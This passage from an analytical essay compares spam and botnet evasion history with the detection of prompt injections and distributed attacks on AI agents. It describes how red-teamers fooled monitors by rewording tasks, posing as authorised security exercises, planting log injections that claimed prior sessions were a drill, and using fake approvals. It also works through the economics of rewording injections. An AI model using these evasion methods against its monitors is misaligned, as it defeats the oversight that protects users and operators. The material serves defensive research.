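| The most unusual messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

With so few scenarios, the differences between detectors could partly be luck. The rewriting method is still informative because it used detector feedback, which the A²FV tests left out. A second model rewrote each suspicious session up to six times and received the single-session detector's objections after each attempt. It received no feedback from the detector that processed the full log, yet that detector's results fell almost as much. Many of the rewrites presented the sessions as authorised work, such as a security exercise, and both detectors treated this explanation as valid.

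Reading every session together creates another risk, because the log itself can contain an injection. In some scenarios, harmless-looking messages combined into an instruction to the model reviewing them. In others, the attacker added a final session claiming that everything before it had been a drill.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor in heavier traffic. The attackers are customers of an AI provider who split a hacking task across several accounts so that each request looks innocent. An ordinary monitor first gives every request a suspicion score. The system then embeds the request and groups it with similar ones from all accounts. When a group has enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. About 99% of requests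 have almost no extra delay.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helped in both settings, but a campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused even one of its requests. A refusal rate of 1.47% also means refusing about 400 conversations in a stream of 27,200 harmless ones. Real traffic may contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor did worse as that ratio grew.

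Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months. Unlike the attackers in the A²FV tests, they could see their suspicion scores and which group each request had joined. They found that renaming files or rewording a task could scatter an attack across neighbouring groups and delay its detection. Brown and colleagues responded by changing the monitor to check several related groups for each request instead of only the nearest. They acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough work into disguising the tasks can still complete some of them.

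The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks that it wasn't designed to find. The testers tended to retry variations of the same jailbreak from new accounts, and the failed attempts accumulated in the same groups. The monitor also caught testers trying to fool the language model with fake approvals in 528 of 644 sessions.

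## What attackers could change, what they could not, and what it cost them

The testers who attacked that monitor could rename files and reword their requests, but the agents still had to do the hacking. Attackers in the earlier cases could also change some features of an attack very easily, while other features were part of how the attack worked or made money.

In the table, "in tests" means that researchers played the attacker.

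| Case | What defenders grouped | What attackers varied | What stayed the same | How attackers responded | What defenders did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk email, 1998–2005 | Messages with the same signature | Random characters, encoding | The sales pitch | Added ordinary words, then used botnet templates | Combined several signatures, checked links and senders |
| Rewritten web articles, 2012 | Pages sharing words the software couldn't replace | Synonyms | Names and unlisted words | No response recorded | Compared names and numbers once models did the rewriting |
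| Botnet spam, 2007–2010 | Messages from one template | Phrases, links, random strings | The template's fixed text | Tested templates on a copy of a spam filter | Went after the control servers |
| Infected machines, 2007–2025 | Machines with similar traffic and activity | Addresses, domains, contact times | The bots' program and orders | Moved to new servers, often within months | Seized servers and domains again |
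| Shops advertised by spam, 2010 | Shops that used the same bank | Domains, hosting, wording | A few willing banks | Switched banks, mostly among the same few | Proposed that card issuers refuse the payments |
| Social media accounts, 2013 | Accounts that acted on the same object together | Accounts | Targets and internet addresses | Reused some accounts after a security check | Caught some of them again |
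| Spam reworded by models, 2022–2025 | Emails that looked like versions of one message | Wording and tone | Links, servers, methods of persuasion | Added hidden text | Trained filters on new wordings |
| Injections on the web, 2025–2026 | Injections that shared most of their words | Numbers and topics | Nearly all the wording | Little sign of rewording so far | Generated variants for training |
| Prompts and planted passages, 2025–2026 | Texts with similar embeddings | Wording | The request or claim | Chose dissimilar copies or planted fewer (in tests) | No tested answer yet |
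| Agent sessions, 2026 | Sessions with similar tool calls and style | Style, timing, order of calls | The actions the attack required | Added decoy calls (in tests) | Used the score to rank sessions, not to block them |

In four of the ten cases, nobody has recorded a response by real attackers, so the table doesn't show that attackers always adapt. Most people who put injections on web pages have had no reason to reword them, because few lose anything when a detector groups their copies.

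### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game in which each player weighs costs against gains. A spammer has no reason to change a message that already gets through, or to spend more on a change than it will earn. If x is the original message and x′ the altered one, the spammer makes the change only when

W(x, x′) < ΔU

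where W is the total cost of the changes and ΔU is the gain from getting the message past the filter.

The filter in the experiment was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a score for each word and flags any message whose total passes a threshold. Suppose a message is 5 points over the threshold. Replacing "free" with a synonym lowers the total by 3, and replacing "sale" lowers it by 2.5, so the two changes together get the message through. The spammer in the experiment gained 20 units from each success. If each replacement subtracts one unit from that gain, the spammer still nets 18.

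Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. They compared an ordinary filter with one that anticipated the spammer's best changes:

| What the spammer did | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that anticipated changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |

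Neither filter flagged more than two legitimate messages. But the second filter was given the exact cost of each change to the spammer and how the spammer would choose among them, information no real filter has. The spammer also knew the ordinary filter's word scores. A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge and showed on spam data that an attacker can learn enough about a simple filter to write messages that evade it.

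When Dalvi's team let spammers and filters keep adapting to each other, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Spammers added harmless-looking words until those words appeared in so much spam that the next filter no longer treated them as signs of legitimate email. Spammers then dropped the words, which made them look harmless again, and the cycle repeated. Defenders should therefore be slow to delete old signatures. Spammers were still padding emails with hidden text two decades later.

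In Dalvi's game, each word the spammer replaced added to the cost, so a thorough rewrite cost far more than a few synonyms. A language model can now rewrite the whole message for a fraction of a cent. The inequality still holds, but its left side, the cost of the change, is now close to zero for wording.

### Effort and lost usefulness

*Towards Systematic Evaluation of the Evadability of Bot/Botnet Detection Methods* (Stinson and Mitchell, 2008) divides the burden of evading detection into two parts. One is the work of changing the bot, rated from low (no change to its source code) to very high (extensive changes). The other is how much less useful the botnet becomes, for example because it attacks more slowly or has fewer bots available.

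They applied this to six detectors, including BotMiner, and concluded that botnet operators could evade five of them without losing anything. The exception was BotHunter, which looked for certain combinations of suspicious events within a few minutes. Bots could evade it by spacing out their actions, but this slowed their attacks.

BotMiner's designers expected most countermeasures to make a botnet less useful. Stinson and Mitchell disagreed about random padding, because a control channel is idle most of the time and adding junk data to it takes nothing away from the attack. Both teams were relying on judgement, as neither tested padding against BotMiner.

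The same padding would also have defeated two of the other detectors, so running all three together would have added little protection against it. Stinson and Mitchell saw value in any detector that forces attackers to use a new and difficult tactic. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly argues that a prompt injection attacker has more trouble evading several independent signals at once than a stronger version of one. But the signals have to be independent. A new pretext written in a new voice changes both an injection's embedding and its writing style, so using those two signals together adds less protection than it appears to.

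Stinson and Mitchell thought the best detectors would force an operator to choose between being caught and having a less useful botnet. That advice holds up better today than their ratings of how much effort each evasion takes. All six evasions required at least a small change to the bot's source code, or a kit that made one, and a coding model can now do much of that work, but it can't restore the usefulness an attack loses by changing. To detect injections, defenders should therefore look for features that attackers can change only by giving up some of the money or data they are after.

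### The price of rewording a campaign

A rough calculation shows how little the wording protects defenders. It rests on these assumptions:

- The attacker places 300 copies of an injection, and one agent reads each copy.
- If the copies are identical, defenders recognise them after 30 agents have read one and block the other 270. If the copies are all different, defenders block none.
- Rewording costs 0.17 cents a copy, as it did in the 2024 SpamAssassin experiment, or 51 cents in all.
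- Rewording doesn't change how often the injection works.

If p is the injection's success rate and V the value of one success, rewording pays when

0.51 < 270 × p × V

The best available figures for p come from Khodayari and colleagues' experiment with injections found on real pages. Models followed 1.6% of the injections overall, 0.2% in the page format that worked best for defenders, and up to 8% when small models received plain text. The last column below applies the same reasoning to a defender who blocks a shared domain instead of shared wording. It assumes a price of $1 per domain, roughly the bulk price in 2010.

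| Success rate | Expected successes from 300 copies | Rewording pays if a success is worth more than | A new domain for every copy pays if a success is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6 | $0.94 | $556 |
| 1.6% | 4.8 | $0.12 | $69 |
| 8% | 24 | $0.02 | $14 |

One attacker described earlier used an injection to ask agents for $5,000. For that payoff, an attacker would buy 300 domains even at the lowest success rate. Someone hoping for a few advertising clicks would reword the text but keep the same domain.

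These success rates may not apply to serious attacks. The models only had to summarise a page, and most of the injections asked for something harmless. A guarded agent might refuse far more often if asked to pay money. But even at a tenth of the lowest rate in the table, rewording would still be profitable if each success were worth more than about $10.

An attacker may pay nothing for the model. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool sold on criminal forums that runs on other people's AI accounts. Renting an injection service costs more than the rewording. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the cheapest advertised services cost about $150 a month. That adds $31 to the cost of each success at a 1.6% success rate.

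Defenders can also buy or rent the tools attackers use. Zhang's team learned which words to compare by buying The Best Spinner for $77, and a defender could get a month of sample injections for $150 from a tool that criminals are using. Any features the tool can't vary would appear in all its customers' attacks, so the samples would be more useful for recognising the tool than for identifying one attacker.

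The calculation fits payment accounts less well. An attacker in 2010 couldn't have opened 300 merchant accounts for one campaign, but cryptocurrency addresses are free. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the scam sites Zscaler found pushed agents to pay in cryptocurrency.

### Where the comparison with spam fails

Spammers had to send many messages, which gave defenders copies to compare, but someone attacking an AI agent may need only one successful injection. The number of copies matters because the number of pairs to compare grows roughly with its square. If an attacker rewords an injection so that any two copies have a 1% chance of looking alike, 300 copies make 44,850 pairs, of which about 450 match. Each copy then matches about three others on average, which is enough to join most of the campaign into one group if the matches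 are spread at random. Ten copies make 45 pairs, and the chance that none of them match is 64%.

A large campaign can therefore be detected even after excellent rewording, as long as harmless texts match each other much less than 1% of the time. BinaryShield's false-positive rate on full paraphrases was about 8%, so in a large log the 450 true matches would be hard to find among the false ones.

Agent operators can see what happens after a message arrives, an advantage that mail filters lacked. A mail provider usually couldn't tell whether a recipient had bought the pills advertised in a spam message, but a company's gateway records every tool call an agent makes. Park and colleagues point out that an attacker can reorder these calls only as far as the required actions allow.

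The gateway can also change what the agent sees. Park's team describes an optional probe that offers one session in ten a second name for a tool, such as "search_v2" for "search". An agent that checks its list of tools at the start works normally, while one following a rigid script may call the old name, fail and try something else. How it recovers might help link it to other sessions. The main results all came from tests with the probe off, so its value is unknown.

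Evidence about a campaign may be scattered among companies that don't share it. Email had the same problem, but DCC and Razor gave mail providers a common place to compare signatures. Park's system assumes one gateway under one administration, and BinaryShield connects services within a single company. Gill and colleagues liken their fingerprints to the signatures that antivirus companies have exchanged for decades. However, a malware signature reveals nothing about the victim, while a suspicious prompt may be a customer's private question.

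The privacy problem is smaller for indirect injections on public web pages, because the attacker wrote the text and anyone can read it. A company could share the injected sentence and leave out what its user was doing. For injections in private emails and documents, Park and colleagues suggest private set intersection, a method that lets two organisations find the items they have in common without revealing the rest. Its standard form finds only exact matches, so it would match a link or payment address but miss a paraphrase. This is another reason to extract links and payment addresses from an injection before comparing anything else.

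Attackers can also practise on copies of any detector whose code is public, as Cutwail's customers did with SpamAssassin. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the strongest attack's average success against defences on one small model rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacker could adapt. Those defences try to stop individual attacks. Grouping attacks may be slightly harder to practise against, because whether two copies of an attack are grouped together also depends on what else is in the defender's log, which the attacker can't see.

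### Defenders who write their own variants

Defenders can use language models to reword attacks too. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for the Gemini features in products such as Gmail and Docs. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether it duplicates a known one and add it to a catalogue. A system called Simula then generates variants of it. Google retrains its classifiers on some of the variants and tests them on the rest. It also uses the variants to refine the instructions for its model-based defences and to train Gemini. It then simulates attacks on its products with and without each new defence.

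This is a practical version of Dalvi's second filter, which did better because it anticipated the attacker's changes. Google can generate many plausible moves instead of calculating the attacker's best one. The post reports a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic data but no detection rates, so how well this works is unclear. It lists four sources of new attacks: Google's human testers, its automated tests, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. Attacks caught in users' own mail aren't on the list, so the generated variants may resemble researchers' attacks more than criminals'.

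Retraining takes time, so Google also has defences that staff can change through a settings file. Staff can block a text pattern, remove suspicious links, require the user's confirmation or forbid certain sequences of tool calls. A text pattern will miss the next paraphrase, just as Judo's patterns would. A rule that an agent may not read a private file and then send an email works however the attacker phrases the request, but it also blocks users who want the agent to do both.

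The variants could also help with grouping, although Gavish doesn't mention this use. Every variant comes from a known original, so a defender could measure how similar the versions of one attack usually are and set a similarity threshold from that. The threshold would be too strict if attackers used a different model or tried harder to make their copies differ.

### Which signals should weaken first

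If attackers make the easiest changes first, signals should weaken roughly in order of how hard they are to change. Wording and cryptocurrency addresses come first because changing them takes almost no effort. Writing style should follow, since the attacker only has to give the rewording model one more instruction. Embeddings should last somewhat longer, because the attacker has to invent a different pretext for each copy and check that it still works. The action the attack requires and the destination of the money or data should last longest.

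Each prediction below is an inference from the cases and costs above.

| Inference | By | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| In campaigns of 20 or more malicious injections that investigators link through servers, accounts or captured tools, a word overlap of 0.75 will connect fewer than half of the copies. | December 2027 | Word overlap connects at least half of the copies in most such campaigns. |
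| Researchers will document a campaign that gives each copy of an injection its own cryptocurrency address. | December 2027 | Every documented campaign that asks agents for cryptocurrency reuses its addresses. |
| Writing style alone will link the injections of real campaigns with an AUC below 0.6. | June 2028 | Style alone reaches 0.6 or more on campaigns identified without using style. |
| With one false match per 10,000 unrelated pairs, embeddings will link fewer than half of the pairs of copies that use different pretexts. | December 2028 | Embeddings link at least half of these pairs at that rate. |
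| The required action and the final destination of money or data, taken together, will link more copies than wording, style or embeddings do at the same false-positive rate. | December 2029 | Any of the other three does better on campaigns identified through captured tools or arrests. |

The last test can't use campaigns that investigators identified by following the money, because the destination would then win automatically.

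The order of these changes is more certain than their dates. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, reports that criminals on closed forums are developing and selling injection tools, including new techniques such as injections in calendar invitations and malicious advertisements. If a popular tool adds automatic rewording, all its customers will get it at once, and detection based on word overlap could fail within weeks. But Sophos' *AI in the underground* found in 2026 that only a limited number of criminals were using generative AI in their tools, despite growing demand for people who could set it up. Slow adoption would delay the first three changes, but the reasons for expecting them would still hold.

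Most injections on the open web will probably stay repetitive for now, because pranksters and site owners gain little from rewording them. In the October 2025 data from Khodayari and colleagues, the most common 15% of templates covered 95% of injections. This prediction would be wrong if a repeat of their search in October 2027 found that the top 15% covered less than 80%. But a figure near 95% wouldn't show that criminals had failed to adapt, because a search for familiar phrases misses injections that avoid them.

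Comparing injection counts over time requires repeating the original method exactly. Khodayari and colleagues counted 5,408 injections in HTTP headers among 1.2 billion pages, or about 4.5 per million. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) searched 217 million responses and found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but classified only 30 cases as injection attempts, about 0.14 per million. The earlier study treated every header that contained one of its phrases as an injection, and the two studies may also have counted repeated headers differently. Much of the apparent 97% fall in a year could therefore come from the different definitions.
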